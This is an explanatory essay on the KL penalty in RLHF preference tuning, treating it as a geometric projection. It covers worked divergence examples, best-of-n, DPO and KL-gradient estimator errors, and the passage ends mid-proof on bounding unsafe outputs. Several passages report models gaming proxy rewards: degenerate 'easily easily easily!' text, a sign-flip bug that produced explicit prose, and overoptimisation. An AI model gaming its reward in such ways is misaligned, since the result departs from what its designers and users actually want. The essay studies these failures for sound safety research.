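# The KL penalty in preference tuning as a geometric constraint on novelty

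## What is the KL penalty, and what is it meant to prevent?

The KL penalty is a deduction from a language model's score, during training on human preferences, that grows as the model moves away from an earlier version of itself. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and preference training shifts those probabilities towards responses that people favour. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory, measures how far the probabilities have shifted. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the penalty as the most popular way of restraining this kind of training.

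### How preference tuning works

Preference tuning usually starts from a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Such a model continues text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT in three steps that became standard. First, they trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate good responses demonstrated by a team of 40 contractors. Second, the contractors ranked alternative responses to the same prompt, and the team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Third, they applied reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, without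 further human labels. In this step, the model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable.

The reward model learns from comparisons because people find it hard to give consistent absolute scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained theirs on pairs of summaries. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the training loss is

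$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two rewards is then the predicted log odds that a person prefers one response to the other, and a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.72 to 1. The result is only a proxy reward. It approximates the true reward, meaning what the designers want, and it does so from noisy evidence: researchers on the summarisation project who compared the same summaries agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.

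### The penalised objective

The model under training is the policy, written $\pi$. The fixed earlier model is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it is usually the supervised model from the first step. For each prompt, training seeks the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

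The first term is the average proxy reward $r$ over responses $y$ that the policy generates. The second is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, multiplied by the penalty coefficient $\beta$, which sets how much reward is needed to offset each unit of divergence. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, and at $\beta = 0$ only the reward counts. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used $\beta = 0.1$ for summaries of news articles, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's outputs. A policy that diverges by 10 units must therefore gain one standard deviation of reward to offset the penalty. The exact optimum of the objective is the tilted distribution, which is the reference model with each response reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$.

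### KL divergence by hand

For one prompt, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is the log ratio of policy probability to reference probability, averaged over the policy's own outputs. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, and tuning has made the fourth much more common.

| Response | Reference | Policy | Log ratio | Policy × log ratio |
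|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.916 | −0.183 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.405 | −0.041 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.079 | 0.832 |

The last column adds up to 0.608 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability. Single terms can be negative, as they are for A and C, but the total is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

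The divergence in this example becomes 0.415 nats if the two distributions are swapped, so that the average is taken over the reference model's outputs. A true distance would be the same both ways, which is one reason why Lambert treats the common phrase "KL distance" as a colloquialism. The asymmetry is mild here but drastic at the extremes. In the original direction, a policy that drops D and shares its 5 percent among the other responses in proportion has a divergence of 0.05 nats. A policy that always answers D has a divergence of 3 nats (the logarithm of 20), and one that gives any probability to a response the reference model could never produce has an infinite divergence. In the opposite direction, dropping D would make the divergence infinite, while giving 5 percent of the probability to a new response would produce a divergence of only 0.05 nats. Preference tuning therefore uses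 the original direction, which penalizes a policy lightly for dropping a response and heavily for adding a new one.

That direction is also easier to estimate. Reinforcement learning already samples responses from the policy, so a trainer can sum each response's token log probabilities under both models and subtract the reference model's total from the policy's. The average of these differences estimates the divergence.

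### Long responses

A response is a string of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of each token given what came before. The log of a product is a sum. If $s_t$ stands for the prompt and the tokens before position $t$, it follows that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

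By the chain rule, the divergence of the whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, with the expectation taken over responses sampled from the policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used the same decomposition to turn a penalty on whole sequences into a penalty at every step. Ouyang and colleagues also applied the penalty at each token.

A small divergence per token adds up over a long response. At 0.01 nats per token, the policy's chosen tokens are typically about 1 percent more probable than under the reference model, which no reader would notice in any one sentence. Over 10,000 tokens, the divergence totals 100 nats, and the policy's typical response is roughly $10^{43}$ times more probable than under the reference model. The early experiments used much shorter texts. Ziegler and colleagues trained their model on 24-token continuations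 and adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen KL budget, the total divergence over the response. The budget was 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. These budgets allow 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token, far more than 0.01, although the totals are at most a tenth of 100 nats. A reported KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to a token or a response.

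### Best-of-n as a yardstick

Nats are hard to picture, and a simpler way of using a proxy reward gives them some meaning. In best-of-n sampling nobody trains the model any further. One draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This too amounts to a new distribution over responses, and Stiennon and colleagues gave its divergence from the reference model as

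$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula follows from ranks. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given one. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, it has density $n u^{n-1}$, and the average log of that density is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. Here $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$, so the average is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

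By this calculation, best-of-4 sampling gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, close to the shift in the four-response example. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took n up to 1,000, which gives about 6 nats, and then to 60,000, which gives about 10. Reaching 100 nats this way would take more than $10^{43}$ draws.

The derivation assumes that ties and repeats are negligible. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound, though many earlier papers had used it as an equality. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 has the higher reward. As n grows, selection makes 1 almost certain, so the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is nearly exact when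 n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, a condition that long free-form answers often meet and yes-or-no answers do not.

### Where the penalty came from

The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises a reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques and colleagues applied it to neural networks already trained on data. They took a network trained to predict the next note of a melody and tuned it with rewards for obeying rules of music theory, which capture only part of what makes a tune good. Earlier work had used pretraining only as a starting point and let reinforcement learning overwrite what the network had learned. To prevent this, Jaques's team kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised the tuned one for diverging from it.

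Two 2019 papers applied the method to language and human preferences. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on signs that users were enjoying themselves, such as cheerful replies and typed laughter, with an extra reward for asking questions. Without KL control, the chatbot asked a question at every turn and filled each utterance to its 30-token maximum, with phrases like "where did you say to me?". Human raters gave it 2.36 out of 7 for fluency, against 3.24 for a version with KL control. The error margins on those two scores just touch, but the KL-controlled models' advantage in total ratings was statistically significant.

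Ziegler and colleagues then applied the penalty to GPT-2, a pretrained language model with 774 million parameters. When they trained the model without the penalty, the samples were strings of words such as "easily easily easily!", which scored well on a measure of positive sentiment. They asked labelers to judge only style and explicitly relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

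An accident in the same project shows how narrow that protection is. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish. But it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still pulled the model towards natural language while optimizing for the lowest ratings. Because labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, in readable prose, even when the prompt was innocent.

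The penalty was also meant to keep the policy where the proxy reward is accurate. A reward model learns from a limited range of responses, mostly samples from the reference model and related models, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty for this reason and to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. Ouyang and colleagues added it to reduce overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

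The penalty is also supposed to limit forgetting. Beirami and colleagues state the common assumption that a small divergence implies that the model has largely kept its capabilities. Some evidence for a link comes from experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, cited in Lambert's *Lecture 10*, in which drift from the original model predicted the amount of forgetting with an R² of 0.96. But they measured drift in the opposite direction from the penalty, averaging over the original model's outputs, so the result does not transfer directly. InstructGPT is another reason for caution, because its performance fell relative to GPT-3 on several standard language tests during tuning, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in updates on the original pretraining text. The penalty tied the policy to the supervised model, so it could not restore anything the supervised step had already damaged.

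The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) still described the KL penalty's motivation as "not widely understood", perhaps because the penalty is given so many purposes.

### The other limit, inside PPO

PPO has its own limit on policy change, which is easy to mistake for the KL penalty. At each update, it discourages the policy from moving far from the recent version that generated the latest batch of responses. This controls how fast the policy changes, but many small steps can still take it far from the start because the reference point moves with it. The KL penalty uses a fixed reference point, so it penalizes the total displacement. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning experiments with $\beta$ at zero and PPO's limit in place. The limit slowed the drift from the initial policy, but the KL divergence still grew roughly with the square of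 the number of steps. Several recent recipes for reasoning models and agents keep some version of PPO's limit and omit the KL penalty.

### Two questions about closeness

In the four-response example, the policy raised the probability of response D from 5 percent to 40 percent, with a KL divergence of 0.61 nats. The divergence would be the same whether D were instructions for a crime or a better answer than the reference model usually gives, because it depends only on the probabilities. If the reference model behaves acceptably, how much does a small divergence guarantee about the policy's unsafe behaviour? And how much new behaviour does the same limit on divergence allow?

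## In what sense is the tuned model a projection of the reference model?

Among policies with the same average reward, the KL penalty favours the one with the smallest divergence from the reference model. In geometry, the point in a set nearest to a given point is its projection onto that set, so the tuned model is the projection of the reference model onto the set of policies with that average reward. This description is exact if training can reach every possible distribution over responses, and approximate for real networks and training code.

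### The exact optimum

Fix one prompt, so that a policy is simply a distribution over responses $y$. The tilted distribution is

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is finite whenever the reward has an upper limit. To prove that this is the optimum, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, computes how far an arbitrary policy $\pi$ is from it. The log of $\pi_\beta$ is $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta - \log Z$, so

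$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \log Z.$$

Multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The left side is the penalised objective. On the right, $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on the policy, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the divergence from the tilted distribution $\pi_\beta$. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals $\pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the only policy that reaches the maximum.

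Tilting changes the relative probability of two responses by a factor of $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the two responses keep the ratio they had under the reference model. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, which Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries, a reward difference of one standard deviation multiplies relative probability by about 22,000.

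Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, with $\beta$ as the temperature. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces it through control theory and notes that researchers who tune language models largely rediscovered it.

### Slices of equal reward

The distributions over responses with a given average reward form a slice. As $\beta$ falls from infinity, the tilted distribution moves from the reference model through slices of increasing average reward. Its average reward grows with $1/\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under that distribution, which is positive unless all responses score the same. The path therefore crosses each of these slices only once on its way to the maximum reward.

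The crossing point is the member of the slice closest to the reference model. To see why, take any policy $\pi$ in the same slice as $\pi_\beta$ and split its divergence in two:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_\beta}\Big] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\beta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big].$$

The first term is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. In the second, the log ratio equals $r/\beta - \log Z$, which depends on the response only through its reward. Its average is the same for every policy in the slice, including $\pi_\beta$, for which it is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It follows that

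$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the Pythagorean identity, with KL divergence in the role of squared length and the right angle at $\pi_\beta$. Like squared length, KL divergence need not obey the triangle inequality. Any other policy in the slice diverges from the reference model more than $\pi_\beta$ does, by exactly that policy's divergence from $\pi_\beta$. So $\pi_\beta$ is the closest policy in the slice to the reference model, which makes it the reference model's information projection onto the slice.

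We can check this with the earlier four-response example. Suppose response D has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. The example policy and the tilted distribution in the same slice both give D 40 percent, but the tilted distribution keeps A, B and C in their original proportions, at 31.6, 18.9 and 9.5 percent. The tilted distribution's divergence from the reference model is 0.556 nats, and the example policy's divergence from the tilted distribution is 0.052. These add up to 0.608 nats, the example policy's divergence from the reference model. The extra 0.052 nats come from changing the relative proportions of A, B and C, which doesn't increase the expected reward.

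Dymetman obtains the identity from a more general one that also covers policies outside the slice. If $\pi$ has average reward $\mu_\pi$ and the tilted distribution has $\mu_\beta$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{\mu_\pi - \mu_\beta}{\beta}.$$

The last term plays the same role as the correction term in the law of cosines, and it vanishes when the average rewards match. Dymetman proves this using only algebra and the fact that KL divergence is never negative, whereas textbooks usually derive such results from the geometry of curved spaces.

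### A penalty or a budget

Instead of choosing $\beta$, a trainer could set a hard limit on the KL divergence from the reference model and maximize reward within it. The more general identity shows that this gives the same curve. Suppose the limit equals the divergence of $\pi_\beta$ from the reference model. A policy with a higher average reward would exceed the limit by at least the extra reward divided by $\beta$, and a different policy with the same average reward would exceed it by its divergence from $\pi_\beta$. The best policy within the limit is therefore $\pi_\beta$.

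Along the curve, $\beta$ is the rate at which reward rises with divergence, so near the optimum one more nat adds about $\beta$ units of reward. When Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen divergence, they were in effect searching for a point on this curve. Once a policy produces only responses with the maximum reward, allowing more divergence cannot improve its score.

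When there are many prompts, a penalty with a single $\beta$ is equivalent to a limit on the average divergence across them. This lets the policy diverge more on prompts where extra reward requires less divergence. Applying the same limit to every prompt would generally require a different $\beta$ for each.

### Yes-or-no rewards

Many tasks reward a response only for passing a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Dymetman works this case out in full. Let $a$ be the share of the reference model's responses that pass, and $\mu$ the share under the tilted distribution. Tilting multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$:

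$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Every valid response becomes more probable by the same factor, $\mu/a$, and the probability of every invalid one changes by $(1-\mu)/(1-a)$. The divergence is the average log of these factors:

$$\kappa(\mu) = \mu\log\frac{\mu}{a} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-a}.$$

No policy with validity $\mu$ has a smaller KL divergence from the reference model than the tuned model does. Suppose 10 percent of the reference model's outputs are valid and the target is 90 percent. The odds of a valid output must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, so $1/\beta$ is $\ln 81$, or 4.39, and $\beta$ is about 0.23. Each valid output becomes nine times more probable, and each invalid one becomes one-ninth as probable. The KL divergence is $0.9\ln 9 - 0.1\ln 9$, or about 1.76 nats.

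| Valid outputs | β | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (reference model) | infinite | 0 |
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.228 | 1.76 |
| 99% | 0.147 | 2.22 |
| 99.9% | 0.110 | 2.29 |
| 100% (filtered model) | limit of 0 | 2.30 |

The last row is the filtered model, $\pi_*$, which is the reference model conditioned on passing the check. It rules out invalid responses and divides the probability of each valid one by $a$. For any fully valid policy $\pi$, substituting $\pi_{\text{ref}} = a\,\pi_*$ gives

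$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_*) + \log\frac{1}{a}.$$

Among models that produce only valid responses, the filtered model therefore has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model, $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats. You can sample from it without training by drawing from the reference model until a response passes. This takes ten draws on average, and the divergence in nats is the natural log of that number.

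The penalty singles out the filtered model. Without it, every fully valid policy has the same score, even one that repeats a single correct answer. With a small penalty, the ideal optimum comes close to the filtered model and keeps the reference model's proportions among valid answers. The divergence of $\pi_*$ from the tilted distribution is $-\log\mu$, which is 0.11 nats at 90 percent validity and falls to zero as $\beta$ does. The divergence in the opposite direction is infinite at every positive $\beta$, because the tilted distribution still produces some invalid responses. Ordinary language models also produce some, so a trainer cannot simply replace $\pi_\beta$ with $\pi_*$ as the target of the usual objective.

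The same $\beta$ can have very different effects on different reference models. To reach 90 percent validity, a model that starts at 50 percent needs a $\beta$ of 0.455 and a KL divergence of only 0.37 nats, while one that starts at 90 percent needs no tuning. Dymetman therefore prefers to specify the target validity, estimate the reference model's validity rate $a$ from a batch of its outputs, and calculate $\beta$ from both.

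### The projection onto what a network can represent

The identity for the penalised objective holds for every policy, so it still holds when the policy is restricted to the family of distributions that a neural network can produce. Training a network on that objective therefore means looking for the policy in that family with the smallest $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. Swamy's lecture notes, *The Information Geometry of RLHF* (2025), describe this as a reverse-KL projection of the tilted distribution onto the available policies.

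Tuning involves two projections. The ideal projection takes the reference model to the tilted distribution, assuming all distributions are available. The network's projection takes the tilted distribution to the nearest policy the network can represent. If the network can represent the tilted distribution exactly, the second projection changes nothing. Otherwise the tuned model is off the curve, and the Pythagorean identity need not hold for it, because the proof relied on a log ratio that depends only on the reward. The log ratio between an arbitrary network and the reference model can depend on anything in the response.

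Swamy also treats reward model training as a projection from the human comparisons onto the set of available reward models. Errors in this projection affect every later step. The slices group policies by proxy reward, so two policies in the same slice can differ greatly in true reward.

### The reward as evidence

The tilted distribution has the same form as a Bayesian posterior, which is a prior multiplied by the likelihood of the evidence and then rescaled. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood, which makes the tilted distribution the posterior.

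To make this precise, they introduce an event $O$, that a response is acceptable, and set its probability given the response to $e^{r(y)}$, with rewards of zero or less. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. For any policy $\pi$, a standard inequality then gives

$$\log p(O) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

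The right side is the penalised objective with $\beta = 1$, and the gap between the two sides is the policy's divergence from the posterior. Variational inference is the statistical method of reducing this gap.

On this reading, $\beta$ determines how heavily the likelihood counts. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the likelihood to the tenth power, as though ten independent judges had given the same verdict. If the reward is a noisy proxy, a small $\beta$ therefore counts one uncertain judgement many times.

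Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models. They point out that maximising reward without the penalty degrades the text, whereas methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution work well even when they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They also value separating the choice of target from the method of approximating it. Drawing responses until one passes a filter and training with a KL penalty then become two ways of approximating a target. But the argument does not show that the tilted distribution is the right target, since its quality depends on the reward. Mathematically, their Bayesian account restates the identity for the penalised objective, and they acknowledge that it offers little guidance on settings such as $\beta$.

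The geometry partly explains why Bai and colleagues found that reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. If the reward has standard deviation $\sigma$ under the reference model, tilting that model slightly toward higher reward raises the average reward by about $\sigma^2/\beta$ and produces a divergence of about $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats. The gain is then about $\sigma$ times the square root of twice the divergence. A policy that stays near the curve of tilted models should follow this rule at first, and if rewards are normally distributed under the reference model, the rule holds along the entire curve.

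### Running the formula backwards

The formula for the tilted distribution turns a reward into a policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), inverts it. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

So any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference model is the exact optimum for some reward. In the four-response example, with $\beta = 1$, that reward is the column of log ratios.

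The term with $Z$ is an obstacle, because computing it would require a sum over all possible responses. But $Z$ depends only on the prompt, and the usual preference model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term cancels, which leaves the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

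for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. A trainer can minimise this directly on a dataset of comparisons, without a separate reward model and without sampling from the policy. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the KL constraint is now implicit in the use of the reference model.

The same preference produces a larger shift in probability when $\beta$ is smaller. In the example, tuning made D eight times more probable and A two and a half times less probable, a relative shift of 20 to 1. This shift implies that people prefer D to A 95 percent of the time if $\beta = 1$, but only 57 percent of the time if $\beta = 0.1$.

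With unlimited data on every pair of responses and an unrestricted policy, DPO and the two-stage method have the same solution, but in practice they can differ. Swamy describes DPO as a single projection from the preference data onto policies, whereas the two-stage method projects first onto reward models and then onto policies. The DPO loss depends only on pairs in the dataset. If a policy halves the probability of both responses in a pair, the loss does not change, and the freed probability can go to responses that nobody has compared. An explicit KL penalty would reflect this shift because it is averaged over the responses the policy now produces. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO behaves outside its data and whether it suffers from overoptimisation.

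### Limited models and imperfect training

Dymetman shows how far a restricted policy can end up from the ideal, using an example that can be calculated exactly. Responses are three tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of three, and valid if the first and last tokens match. About 35 percent of the reference model's responses are valid. The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token from the previous one alone, so it cannot make the last token depend on the first as the filtered model does.

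As $\beta$ fell, validity rose to nearly 100 percent, but the policy moved first closer to the filtered model and then away from it. Dymetman measured the distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance settled near 0.67, although there are bigram policies only about 0.37 from the filtered model. The objective favoured a policy that nearly always gave one valid response over one that covered more of them. This is a toy example, but theorists have proved that some simple checks also produce filtered models that no ordinary token-by-token model can match.

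Even when the network can represent the target, training may not find it. Dymetman repeated the experiment with a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. With a small $\beta$, gradient ascent from the reference model still ended near a single response. Starting instead from a solution for a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, accordingly treats PPO as just one approximate way to optimise the penalised objective.

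Training can also stall before the policy is close to the target. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) extends an earlier result about vanishing gradients to the penalised objective. The gradient is close to zero when nearly all of the policy's responses to a prompt receive the same reward. A rare response with a much higher reward may dominate the tilted distribution but barely affect training, because the policy hardly ever samples it.

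### Errors in the KL gradient

Many training programs do not even follow the gradient of the penalised objective. They estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, usually with one of three formulas that John Schulman set out in a blog post. If $\rho$ is the policy's probability for the sampled token divided by the reference model's, the estimators are

$$k_1 = \log\rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log\rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1 + \log\rho.$$

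On average, $k_1$ and $k_3$ both equal the KL divergence at that token, while $k_2$ is slightly biased. $k_3$ is attractive for measurement because it is never negative and is usually less noisy than $k_1$. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, made it common to add $k_3$ directly to the training loss.

A good measurement does not guarantee a good gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each sample and the frequency of the samples, so the full gradient has two parts:

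$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[k] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

Placing the estimator in the loss and differentiating it gives only the first part, while subtracting it from the reward as a fixed number gives only the second. Tang and Munos (2025) worked out what differentiating each estimator does in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using $k_1$ and $k_3$ both in the loss and in the reward.

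| Estimator and position | Average gradient, for a single choice | Training by Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ in reward | correct | stable |
| k₁ in loss | zero | often unstable |
| k₂ in loss | correct | not tested |
| k₃ in reward | correct gradient minus that of the reversed divergence | partial or complete collapse |
| k₃ in loss | that of the reversed divergence | stable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise. With $k_3$ in the reward, the training step lowers the intended divergence but raises the reversed one, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, so it can push the policy away from the reference model.

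GRPO's usual choice, $k_3$ in the loss, penalises the reversed divergence instead of the intended one. The correct gradient weights each sampled token by $\log\rho$, while $k_3$ in the loss weights it by $1 - 1/\rho$, which Liu, Liu and colleagues describe as a first-order approximation. For a token that has become 10 percent more probable, the two weights are almost equal, at 0.095 and 0.091. For a token that has become 1,000 times more probable, the correct weight is 6.9 and the $k_3$ weight is just under 1. For one that has become 1,000 times less probable, the weights are −6.9 and −999. Using $k_3$ in the loss therefore penalises dropping responses heavily and adding new ones lightly, which is the opposite of the intended penalty.

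Reversing the divergence also changes the optimum, which Tang and Munos give as $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(c - r(y))$ when the whole response is treated as a single choice. The constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the yes-or-no example, a $\beta$ of 0.23 produces 90 percent validity under the original divergence but only 80 percent under the reversed one. With just two reward values, both formulas preserve the relative probabilities of responses within the valid group and within the invalid group, so the new optimum lies at a different point on the original curve. With three or more values, it generally lies off the curve.

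How much this matters depends on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems and found little difference between using the correct gradient and putting $k_3$ in the loss while the divergence was small. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but putting $k_3$ in the loss reduced it little.

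Shah and colleagues found that $k_1$ in the reward beat $k_3$ in the loss even in ordinary training. With $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative gain for the Qwen model was 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college science questions. For the Llama model, the gains were 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on science. They could not explain the difference. They compared the methods at equal $\beta$, which does not mean equal strength, as the yes-or-no example shows. A larger $\beta$ lowered scores under both methods, so part of the gain may come from a looser constraint.

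A separate error arises because each token affects the ones that follow. An opening word may add almost nothing to the penalty itself and yet commit the response to text that is very improbable under the reference model. The correct gradient therefore penalizes each token by its own log ratio plus those of all later tokens. A loss applied token by token omits the later ratios, even if its estimator is correct for each token on its own. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restores the missing terms. In its main experiment, on mathematical reasoning, this raised the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct, and the policy drifted less than with the usual loss.

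GRPO also changes the reward side of the objective by dividing each response's reward, measured relative to the group average, by the group's standard deviation. Yao and colleagues show that for yes-or-no rewards this amounts to maximising $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the share of valid responses. Its slope grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, faster than the slope of the KL penalty. With an exact KL penalty and a $\beta$ of 0.23, the ideal optimum in the running example would therefore be the filtered model itself, with 100 percent validity instead of 90.

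This normalisation also limits when the advice to put $k_1$ in the reward applies. In their main experiments, Shah and colleagues used a method that subtracts an average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. In GRPO, a penalty placed in the reward is normalised along with it, which distorts the objective, and Yao and colleagues observed training collapse in that configuration. They instead normalise the reward first and then subtract the KL terms.

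According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, nearly every GRPO implementation still uses the biased $k_3$ loss. A published value of $\beta$ therefore does not identify the training target unless the report also states the estimator, its position and the normalisation. The divergence a policy has reached is easier to establish, since one can estimate it from fresh responses regardless of the gradient used to train the policy.

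## What does a small KL divergence guarantee about unsafe behaviour?

A policy's KL divergence from the reference model limits how often the policy can do anything that the reference model rarely does. The limit applies to every kind of behaviour, including kinds nobody has thought to test for. But it is loose, and a policy with a seemingly small divergence can still routinely produce a failure that the reference model produces one time in a million.

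### The bound on the unsafe rate

For a fixed prompt, let $U$ be any set of outputs we call unsafe. The reference model produces an output in $U$ with probability $a$, and the policy does so with probability $\mu$. Merging all outputs into two outcomes, "unsafe" and "safe", cannot raise the KL divergence, so the divergence between the two unsafe rates is at most the divergence between the two models.

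To prove this, split the probability of an unsafe output into the probability of being unsafe at all and the probability of that particular output given that it is unsafe. The ratio between the models then has two factors:

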